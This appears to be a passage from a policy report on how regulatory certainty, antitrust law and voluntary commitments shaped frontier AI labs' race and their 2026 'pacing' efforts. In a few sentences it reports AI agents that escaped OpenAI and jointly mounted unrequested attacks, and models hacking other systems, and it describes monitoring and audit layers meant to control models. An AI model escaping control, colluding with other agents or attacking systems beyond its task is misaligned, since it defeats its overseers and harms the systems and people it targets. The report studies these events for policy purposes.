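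This doesn't settle whether doubt about a law's future affects labs, as Fabrizio found it affects renewable energy investors. SB 53 requires little that is expensive or hard to reverse, so a lab could comply in full even if it expected the law to be gone in a year. Illinois's evaluation requirement will be a better test because it costs more. If labs hire evaluators for one model at a time while the law is under threat, and sign longer contracts once the threat ends, the likely reason will be doubt about whether the law would last.

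Overlap between laws also protects some safety work. The state laws and the European code all call for a published framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks, so a lab that sells in Europe would still need most of these if Congress overrode the states. The lab would benefit more if preemption removed a duty that only one state imposes, such as a stricter audit. Federal preemption may therefore have less effect on existing practice than on future, more demanding state laws.

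### Chinese chatbots that were waiting for approval

China is the best example of rules that opened the way for product releases. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published rules on generative AI in July 2023 that took effect on 15 August. Companies offering services that could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. On 31 August, Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public. Several competitors, including SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu, launched theirs at about the same time.

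Baidu had unveiled Ernie Bot in March but limited it to invited users and business customers. It therefore had a working product, and strongly wanted to launch it publicly, more than five months before it could. The launches came so soon after the rules that the companies can't have built the chatbots in response.

The launches still aren't clear evidence for the value of certainty, because the companies got permission along with clear rules. Baidu needed approval to open Ernie Bot to the public, and with approval it would probably have launched even if no rules had been published. The final rules were also less strict than the April draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version required them only to take effective steps to improve its accuracy.

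China's approval system has since become more detailed and more routine. Under a February 2024 technical standard, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample and refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026.

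A company that knows the test questions, the pass mark and the procedure can plan a launch with some confidence. It can also train its model to pass, as banks learned to satisfy the Basel formula. China's tests deal largely with political and social content, so they changed chatbots' answers more than they reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

There is little sign that the rules changed spending on capabilities. They exempted research and services that companies didn't offer to the public, so labs could train models without approval. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 had already given Chinese companies a reason to invest, while American export controls limited the chips they could buy. Public launches may have helped these companies indirectly by bringing in revenue and user data, but other causes could easily hide such an effect.

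### Comparisons that would show more

To study release timing, researchers could count the days between each model's first launch elsewhere and its release to European users, then compare these delays before and after August 2025. They could also compare Meta, which did not sign the code, with labs that did. If signing gives labs useful certainty, the signatories' delays should have shrunk more than Meta's. In China, researchers could compare public launches, which needed approval, with launches of the same models for business customers.

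Safety practice is harder to measure. The number of published frameworks is a weak measure, since a lab can publish one without spending more time on testing. Better measures would be the weeks of testing before each release, the number of problems that led a lab to delay a release, and how much access the lab gave outside evaluators. Researchers could also compare labs just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, though there may be only a handful of each.

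Legal thresholds could also show whether the rules affected capability research. If labs wanted to avoid the stricter duties, an unusual number of models would be trained with just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes just below a tax threshold. If AI models showed no such pattern, that would suggest that the duties were too light to be worth avoiding, or that labs wanted the extra capability more.

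Most of this information is private, but regulators could collect it. The AI Office can already demand documents from labs and evaluate their models. If it asked every developer for the same figures each year and published them without company names, outsiders could see whether a clearer rule had changed what labs do beyond their paperwork.

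## What competition law lets labs agree on

A lab that wants more time for safety but fears falling behind could ask its rivals to slow down with it. Competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law, may prevent them from agreeing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". If rivals jointly delay a product or limit output, their customers wait longer and may pay more, whatever the rivals' motive.

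### Why a safety motive may not be a defence

US courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case, under a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can answer that the companies could have got the same benefit in a less harmful way. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are among the few that are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without considering any benefits.

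*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that courts sometimes make exceptions for output restrictions, such as when they have little experience with the type of arrangement. A pact between AI labs might qualify. But the labs would still have to defend it under the rule of reason, and a 1978 Supreme Court decision makes that difficult. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

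The claim that racing makes AI dangerous resembles the engineers' argument. One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably stops courts and agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. Labs would do better to argue that their agreement helps the market work, perhaps because customers buy more AI when they can compare test results. That argument supports common tests much better than it supports a limit on training.

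Labs that lost a private antitrust suit could have to pay three times the plaintiffs' losses. If a court found that a six-month slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each, their losses would total $240 million and the labs would owe $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one lab. A lab could therefore pay far more for agreeing with rivals to be careful than for breaking its own safety framework, for which SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million.

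### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

The table gives a rough ranking, since the outcome of a real case would depend on the details.

| Agreement | Legal risk in the US | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety research | Low | Labs may also reveal their product plans |
| Share incident reports | Low | Reports may reveal customers or launch dates |
| Adopt common tests | Low to moderate | Large labs may choose tests that exclude rivals |
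| Hold back models that fail a test | Uncertain, often high | A court may see a restriction of output |
| Limit training or capability growth | Very high | The agreement directly restricts output and innovation |

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss. A 2015 cybersecurity law goes further by exempting the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and this exemption might cover some reports about AI. Labs could lower the risk further by sending incident reports to a neutral body that removes launch dates and customers' names.

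Common tests are riskier because companies can misuse them to exclude rivals. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote an influential American fire safety code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law, even though the association was private and the code concerned safety.

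A joint release threshold is harder to classify. In a scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, a developer pauses work on any model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* considers four ways to arrange this. The pause carries little antitrust risk if each lab chooses it independently, and none if a law requires it. A contract between the labs could well be illegal per se. If the labs sign separate contracts with the same auditor, they have a somewhat better case because an independent party runs objective tests, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. An agreement that delayed only the failed model would probably be easier to defend, since it would work more like a quality standard.

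A joint limit on training is the hardest agreement to defend under competition law because it would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones. Judging by Gan's model, it would also slow the race most. The agreements with the lowest legal risk are therefore those that would hardly affect the race.

### When public statements become an agreement

Section 1 applies only if companies have agreed on something, so a lab may decide on its own to slow down, even in response to a rival slowing down. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough to prove a conspiracy.

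A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may test how far this protects AI labs. Four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. Earlier that month, Amodei had published a three-step plan for pacing, in which he says that some coordination needs government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not internal documents, and that they don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

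Amodei had written that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said his company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs present both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If a court accepts this reasoning, a lab that publicly asks for clearer law may create evidence against itself.

The case looks weaker against some defendants than others. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman matched Amodei's commitment, while SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without announcing similar commitments. But OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That helps the plaintiffs only if the work included an agreement to slow down.

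### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It exempts an agreement that improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. A shared safety test could plausibly meet these conditions. Labs would struggle to justify a limit on capability growth, because they would have to show that slower development was itself progress that benefited consumers.

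The European Commission has punished companies for jointly holding back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. An American antitrust exemption would not protect labs from a similar case in Europe, where they also sell their models.

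### Two lessons from American carmakers

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers shared their patents, which looked like helpful cooperation, but the government said they also agreed that none would install a new device before the others were ready. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by independent companies, the carmakers announced that their own would be ready for the 1966 models.

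The companies settled in 1969 without admitting the allegations, so no court tested them. If they were true, each carmaker had the kind of assurance about its rivals that a careful AI lab wants, but knowing that nobody would sell a cleaner car gave it no reason to build one. An AI agreement could have the same effect if it limited how much safety work a lab could do or advertise. An agreement that set only a minimum would be less dangerous, although labs might still choose a minimum low enough to suit the slowest of them.

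The second case began in July 2019, when Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced that they had accepted California's proposed emission limits. The limits would tighten by 3.7% a year, while the Trump administration had proposed to freeze the national standards. The Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether the four had illegally agreed among themselves. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. A department official later told Congress that the department's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president criticized the deal on Twitter.

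Companies considering a similar agreement could conclude that they may face an inquiry even if they make it with a government and promise to pollute less. The four carmakers stayed in despite the unclear law and signed binding versions in August 2020, along with Volvo. The uncertainty may still have discouraged other carmakers from joining.

### Four ways to reduce the legal risk

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidance on which safety agreements they consider lawful. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. According to the American Action Forum, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, and meanwhile told businesses to consult the statutes and case law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, asked the agencies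 to cover AI safety and security in the new guidelines. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration can withdraw it.

A lab could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this route, though one stressed that replies must be prompt. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. But a letter covers only the plan described, and subscribers could still sue.

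A statutory exemption would protect labs against private suits as well. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed one in June 2026, and in July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let labs share information about serious AI risks and jointly delay or limit the release, development or training of AI, though Schiff's office presents it mainly as a defence against foreign labs that copy American models (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Before limiting anything, labs would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval.

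The bill would give labs less certainty than this suggests. In court, a lab would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was its "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other aim. A lab that also saved billions of dollars on chips might find this hard to prove. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Those risks include threatening AI development by China, so an attorney general who thought a pause would help Chinese labs could try to end it.

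The bill has different weaknesses for the public. It sets no time limit on a joint slowdown, and the notices would be secret. It bars labs from using the information-sharing exemption to fix prices or divide markets, but does not repeat this bar for joint delays. Felstead instead proposes amending the law on joint research to permit restrictions tied to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review. That would address much of the criticism, but labs would have to wait for the process to finish.

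Many critics oppose any exemption. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Ferguson has a good point about the combination. A pact alone would not protect the largest labs, because a newcomer outside it could catch up, but a pact combined with rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow might protect them.

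*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But no exemption was in force when the four consumers sued in September.

Finally, the government could set the limit itself, so labs would need no private agreement. Labs that obey a legal limit don't violate antitrust law, and a government can bind companies that would never sign a pact. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this approach because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. But a legislature may take years to act and may choose the wrong limit, and large labs could lobby for one that suits them.

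Guidance would only make the law clearer, while an exemption would also make it more lenient.

### Obstacle or excuse?

The damage from unclear law is hard to observe because it consists of collaborations that never happen, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out. A possible example is that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in a joint evaluation in 2025, but not their unreleased ones. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this limit, but the labs' wish to protect their secrets would explain it just as well.

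For research, incident reports and tests, the legal risk looks more like an excuse for not cooperating. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. The labs' conduct supports his view. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement without any antitrust exemption. Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the Schiff-Banks bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

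Competition law is a real obstacle to a joint limit on training. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Labs could hardly agree to that by contract without risking a lawsuit they might lose. Even with an exemption, they would need a way to check on one another and a reason to give up revenue.

Labs that blame antitrust law for the lack of a joint limit could test that explanation by sending the Justice Department a specific proposal. If the department objected, Congress would know what an exemption had to cover. If it did not object and the labs still did not go ahead, the reason might be the remaining risk of private lawsuits or the profits they would lose.

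## The 2026 attempt to slow down without binding federal rules

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that the industry should slow down. No federal law limited how fast they could develop AI, and Congress still had not passed one by early December. Their actions in those months are the best evidence so far on whether labs can take more care while their rivals remain free to race.

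### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The labs' safety policies already accounted for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

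Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop training any model whose dangers exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought every lab should do. It now promised to delay development only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

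Both policies make one lab's care depend on what other labs do, as in an assurance game. If every lab adopted OpenAI's clause and promised only to be more careful than the least careful developer, that developer would set the standard for everyone. Anthropic's condition has a different gap. If three labs are close and each believes another is ahead, none of them has to delay. A binding rule for the least careful lab would help with the first problem even if it required nothing new from the rest.

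### A summer of improvised intervention

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models. It set up a 30-day review, but labs could decline to take part, and the government gained no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). An earlier draft had a much longer review period (Stan, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026). Under the signed order, a lab that chose to take part could expect a delay of about a month at most.

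That expectation lasted less than two weeks. On 12 June the government issued its export control directive against Mythos and Fable. OpenAI had a little more warning before officials intervened over GPT-5.6, because it had seen from Anthropic's case that strong hacking abilities could prompt government action. Without a published standard, it still could not predict what officials would ask for.

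Anthropic's loss was clear, since customers could no longer use Fable and the company could not tell when it could sell the model again. For OpenAI, official pressure is harder to separate from the company's own caution. In August it said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). It had already faced both the intervention over GPT-5.6 and the Hugging Face hack.

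These interventions probably held back products more than any AI statute had. But a lab that doesn't know how long a delay will last can't easily plan tests around it, so an improvised delay is likely to improve safety less than a scheduled one of the same length.

By early July, officials and labs were negotiating voluntary standards that would have given labs some of the regulatory certainty they lacked. Stan reports that the standards would have set benchmarks and timelines for new models and clarified who could use the models in the United States and abroad. An announcement seemed possible within a week. But the agreement labs signed with the White House in September contained no release timelines.

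### Amodei's proposal and its supporters

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had two main reasons for wanting to slow down. First, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and he feared it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the agents that escaped from OpenAI had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

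Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He argued that they could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

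The plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, since a lab can admit evaluators without help from its rivals. The third step is the hardest. According to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), Amodei thought governments might most easily agree to ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

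Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz points out that Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly, because Anthropic buys a lot of data-centre capacity from him. In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), the commentator Michael Parekh also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that labs compete for, disagreed.

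The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic and stop open-source development. David Sacks replied that labs could slow down without waiting for a law. Similarly, according to ABC News, Altman would welcome a federal framework but didn't think his company needed one to start work on safety.

A lab could give its endorsement without intending to act on it. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of a lab's intentions, because it gives outsiders a chance to discover that the lab isn't doing what it said.

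### What six companies signed

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese lab signed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

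Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The two sides of the pacing debate read the Accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets Sacks's statement as treating the job as done.

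None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Gan's model predicts the Accord won't slow the race. The second step of Amodei's plan therefore remained undone even though he had signed the Accord.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

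| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Controls on models | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

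These dates make the Accord's timing more certain but add hardly any certainty about its content, because each company sets its own minimum standards. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on 31 December, wait two years for the results, and still have met its own deadline.

The companies must also write their standards before they know what the government will recommend. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The 120 days end around 12 February 2027, almost two weeks after the standards are due. A cautious company might adopt modest standards in January and put off anything expensive until it sees the recommendations.

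### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

Both companies say they slowed some of their own work. On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) observes that their essay named no outside verifier. The essay also appeared about two months after the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals must respond to a pause while it is happening, which OpenAI's competitors could not have done unless OpenAI told them privately.

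Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also published on 30 November. Parekh summarizes the company's other measures, which Amodei called experiments and not permanent commitments:

- It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model from November until at least January.
- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately.
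- It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves the filters that detect misuse.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including some of its most senior capability researchers.

Moving those researchers is perhaps the most convincing of these measures. Amodei could end a delay with one email, but rebuilding a capability team that has lost its senior staff would take longer.

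Amodei called the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He also said that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap between two American labs, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. A lab could absorb one such delay, but four in a row might use up the whole lead.

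No incident caused the delay. Amodei said Anthropic may extend it if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The condition is sensible but vague, since outsiders don't know what would satisfy him.

If every new model must wait 14 days before it can help build its successor, a series of models that each help build the next can have at most 26 generations in a year. No lab produces frontier models nearly that quickly, so the wait barely slows Anthropic today. It would slow development much more if AI began to produce a new generation every few days.

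Both companies were already selling their newest flagship models when these announcements came. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and on 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### What labs would be agreeing to

A common slowdown needs a definition, which the labs don't have. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman presented three proposals the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff in October, and expected the company to struggle to get every lab to agree. The policy writer Anton Leicht went further in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), arguing of a common slowdown that "no one knows what that means".

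Leicht distinguishes three approaches. An input limit restricts the resources, such as computing power, that go into improving AI. A safety gate stops a lab from continuing until it meets a standard. A speed limit allows only so much progress in a given time. Anthropic's delay in pretraining is closest to a safety gate, and its 14-day wait is a speed limit. Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, which would be an input limit. Leicht considers input limits easy to measure but fairly easy to game.

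If nobody works out a good method of pacing in advance, Leicht expects frightened politicians to use a crude one, such as shutting down a lab or banning new models. The summer's interventions make this plausible. Labs that want predictable rules therefore have a reason to help define pacing, even if they would rather not be paced.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on a first limit to development and not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limit would depend partly on a model's perplexity before later stages of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

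Pachocki used the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

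But the labs measure loss differently. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict the same line of code equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one lab splits the line into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second model appears to be much closer to the limit. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still be testing on different material because OpenAI uses its own private code.

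Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan raised a more serious objection on 4 December. If labs limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards models for good results, and this might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of capability gives them scores of 127 and 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief. Under a limit on loss alone, the two models would have counted as nearly equal. Banks exploited the Basel formula similarly, by taking risks that it left out.

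This disagreement would make a common limit hard to set even if every lab wanted one. Pachocki's number could give labs a threshold to coordinate on, like the known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, but only if the labs trusted one another's measurements. Kaplan's reply also called for evaluators embedded in the labs, who could run the same test on every company's models and keep the test material secret.

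### Proposals that would bind every lab

Amodei's second essay outlined a law with five parts. Labs would have to assess a frontier model's risks each time they began to train it or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, and outside evaluators would work inside the labs. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help improve the next one. Finally, labs could not train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

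This goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, whose penalties mostly concerned releases. It would also leave labs less certain about other laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a lab should not escape liability simply by complying. Amodei is asking for more shared restraint without the single set of national rules that OpenAI wants.

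Congress had three major proposals to consider by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference | What it could do to the race |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Stop a dangerous model, with less certainty about what is acceptable |
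| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Labs need approval before they release an advanced model | Delay releases, perhaps while research continues |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside labs, liability for unintended harm, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Slow research itself |

Only the SAFE AI Act would explicitly allow the kind of limit that Amodei's second step requires. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Until then, labs would have a reason to hurry. A limit on growth restricts how quickly a lab can improve from its current level, so a lab that was ahead when the limit took effect could expect to stay ahead. Congress could weaken this incentive by starting the limit sooner or by capping the level of capability instead of its growth.

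### Unable to slow down, or unwilling?

By December the labs had agreed that they should slow down, but each had done only a little. One explanation is that no rule bound their rivals, so a lab that slowed further would have fallen behind. Several observations support this:

- Anthropic chose a wait of 14 days for itself but proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone.
- Both OpenAI and Anthropic had made some of their safety promises depend on rivals well before September, when pacing became a popular cause.
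- Anthropic announced its delay when it had the top-ranked public model, and so had some lead to give up.
- Amodei asked for a law that could stop his own company from training a model.

The other explanation is that the labs had little wish to slow down, and these observations support it:

- An internal safety team and an outside auditor would hardly slow a company down, but the Accord's signatories set no dates for them until more than two months after signing.
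- On the day of the Accord, OpenAI announced a large set of products designed to make AI more independent. Basu also cites a New York Times report from that day that its executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before its models began hacking other systems.
- OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which gave it a strong reason to keep growing.
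- Altman said that labs could begin without a law, so the lack of one can't fully excuse a lab that has not begun.

Neither explanation works in its strongest form. Anthropic delayed training and OpenAI paused it, so some slowdown was possible even when rivals were not bound to join. The labs must also have had some wish to slow down, unless they did so mainly for publicity.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares in Anthropic, by then a listed company, rose on the news of the delay. Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. If shareholders had expected Anthropic to lose its place in the race because of a six-week delay, the price should have fallen. But the shares had dropped below $83 the week before and stood at about $98.85 after the announcement, so they were moving a lot anyway. Shareholders may also have thought the delay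 was too short to matter, in which case their reaction is no evidence of how they would view a longer one.

Precautions that barely slow a lab down are a better test of the explanations. If competition is all that keeps a lab from taking precautions, it should take these promptly and postpone only the ones that would set it back. Anthropic fits this pattern fairly well, since it admitted evaluators within weeks and was cautious about the length of its delays. OpenAI fits it less well. It says it accepted a pause that set it back, but it offered no outside verification in its November essay, even though verification would have slowed it much less. There is too little evidence to judge Google, Meta and xAI. Hassabis and Musk supported pacing in September but didn't announce a delay of their own.

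Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes that a company can draw others towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top", and that it can do this better when it is ahead. If he is right, Anthropic has a safety reason not to fall behind. Mowshowitz objects that by staying in front Anthropic also leads others to develop more powerful AI faster, and that it could set a good example from second place. Whoever is right, a lab that shares Amodei's belief may sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to give up its lead, even when it could survive without it.

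The threat effect may also explain some of the restraint. The companies signed the Accord during a public outcry over AI safety, and Anthropic announced its measures a few weeks after elections that Parekh describes as a "blue wave" for the Democrats, which probably made federal rules more likely. This explanation fits the Accord better than Anthropic's measures, because Anthropic was asking for a strict law.

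The flagship releases in November don't show whether the labs slowed down. Amodei had said from the beginning that pacing didn't mean halting and that progress would "still seem fast", so new models could be expected either way. Only the lab knows when a model would otherwise have appeared. Suppose a lab had planned releases for October and January, and slowed down enough to move them to November and March. Outsiders would see two new models in five months and might reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

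Releases are also better evidence of past research than of present research. The models that went on sale in November came from earlier work, some of it probably done before Amodei's first essay. Any effect of OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November would appear mainly in the models of 2027.

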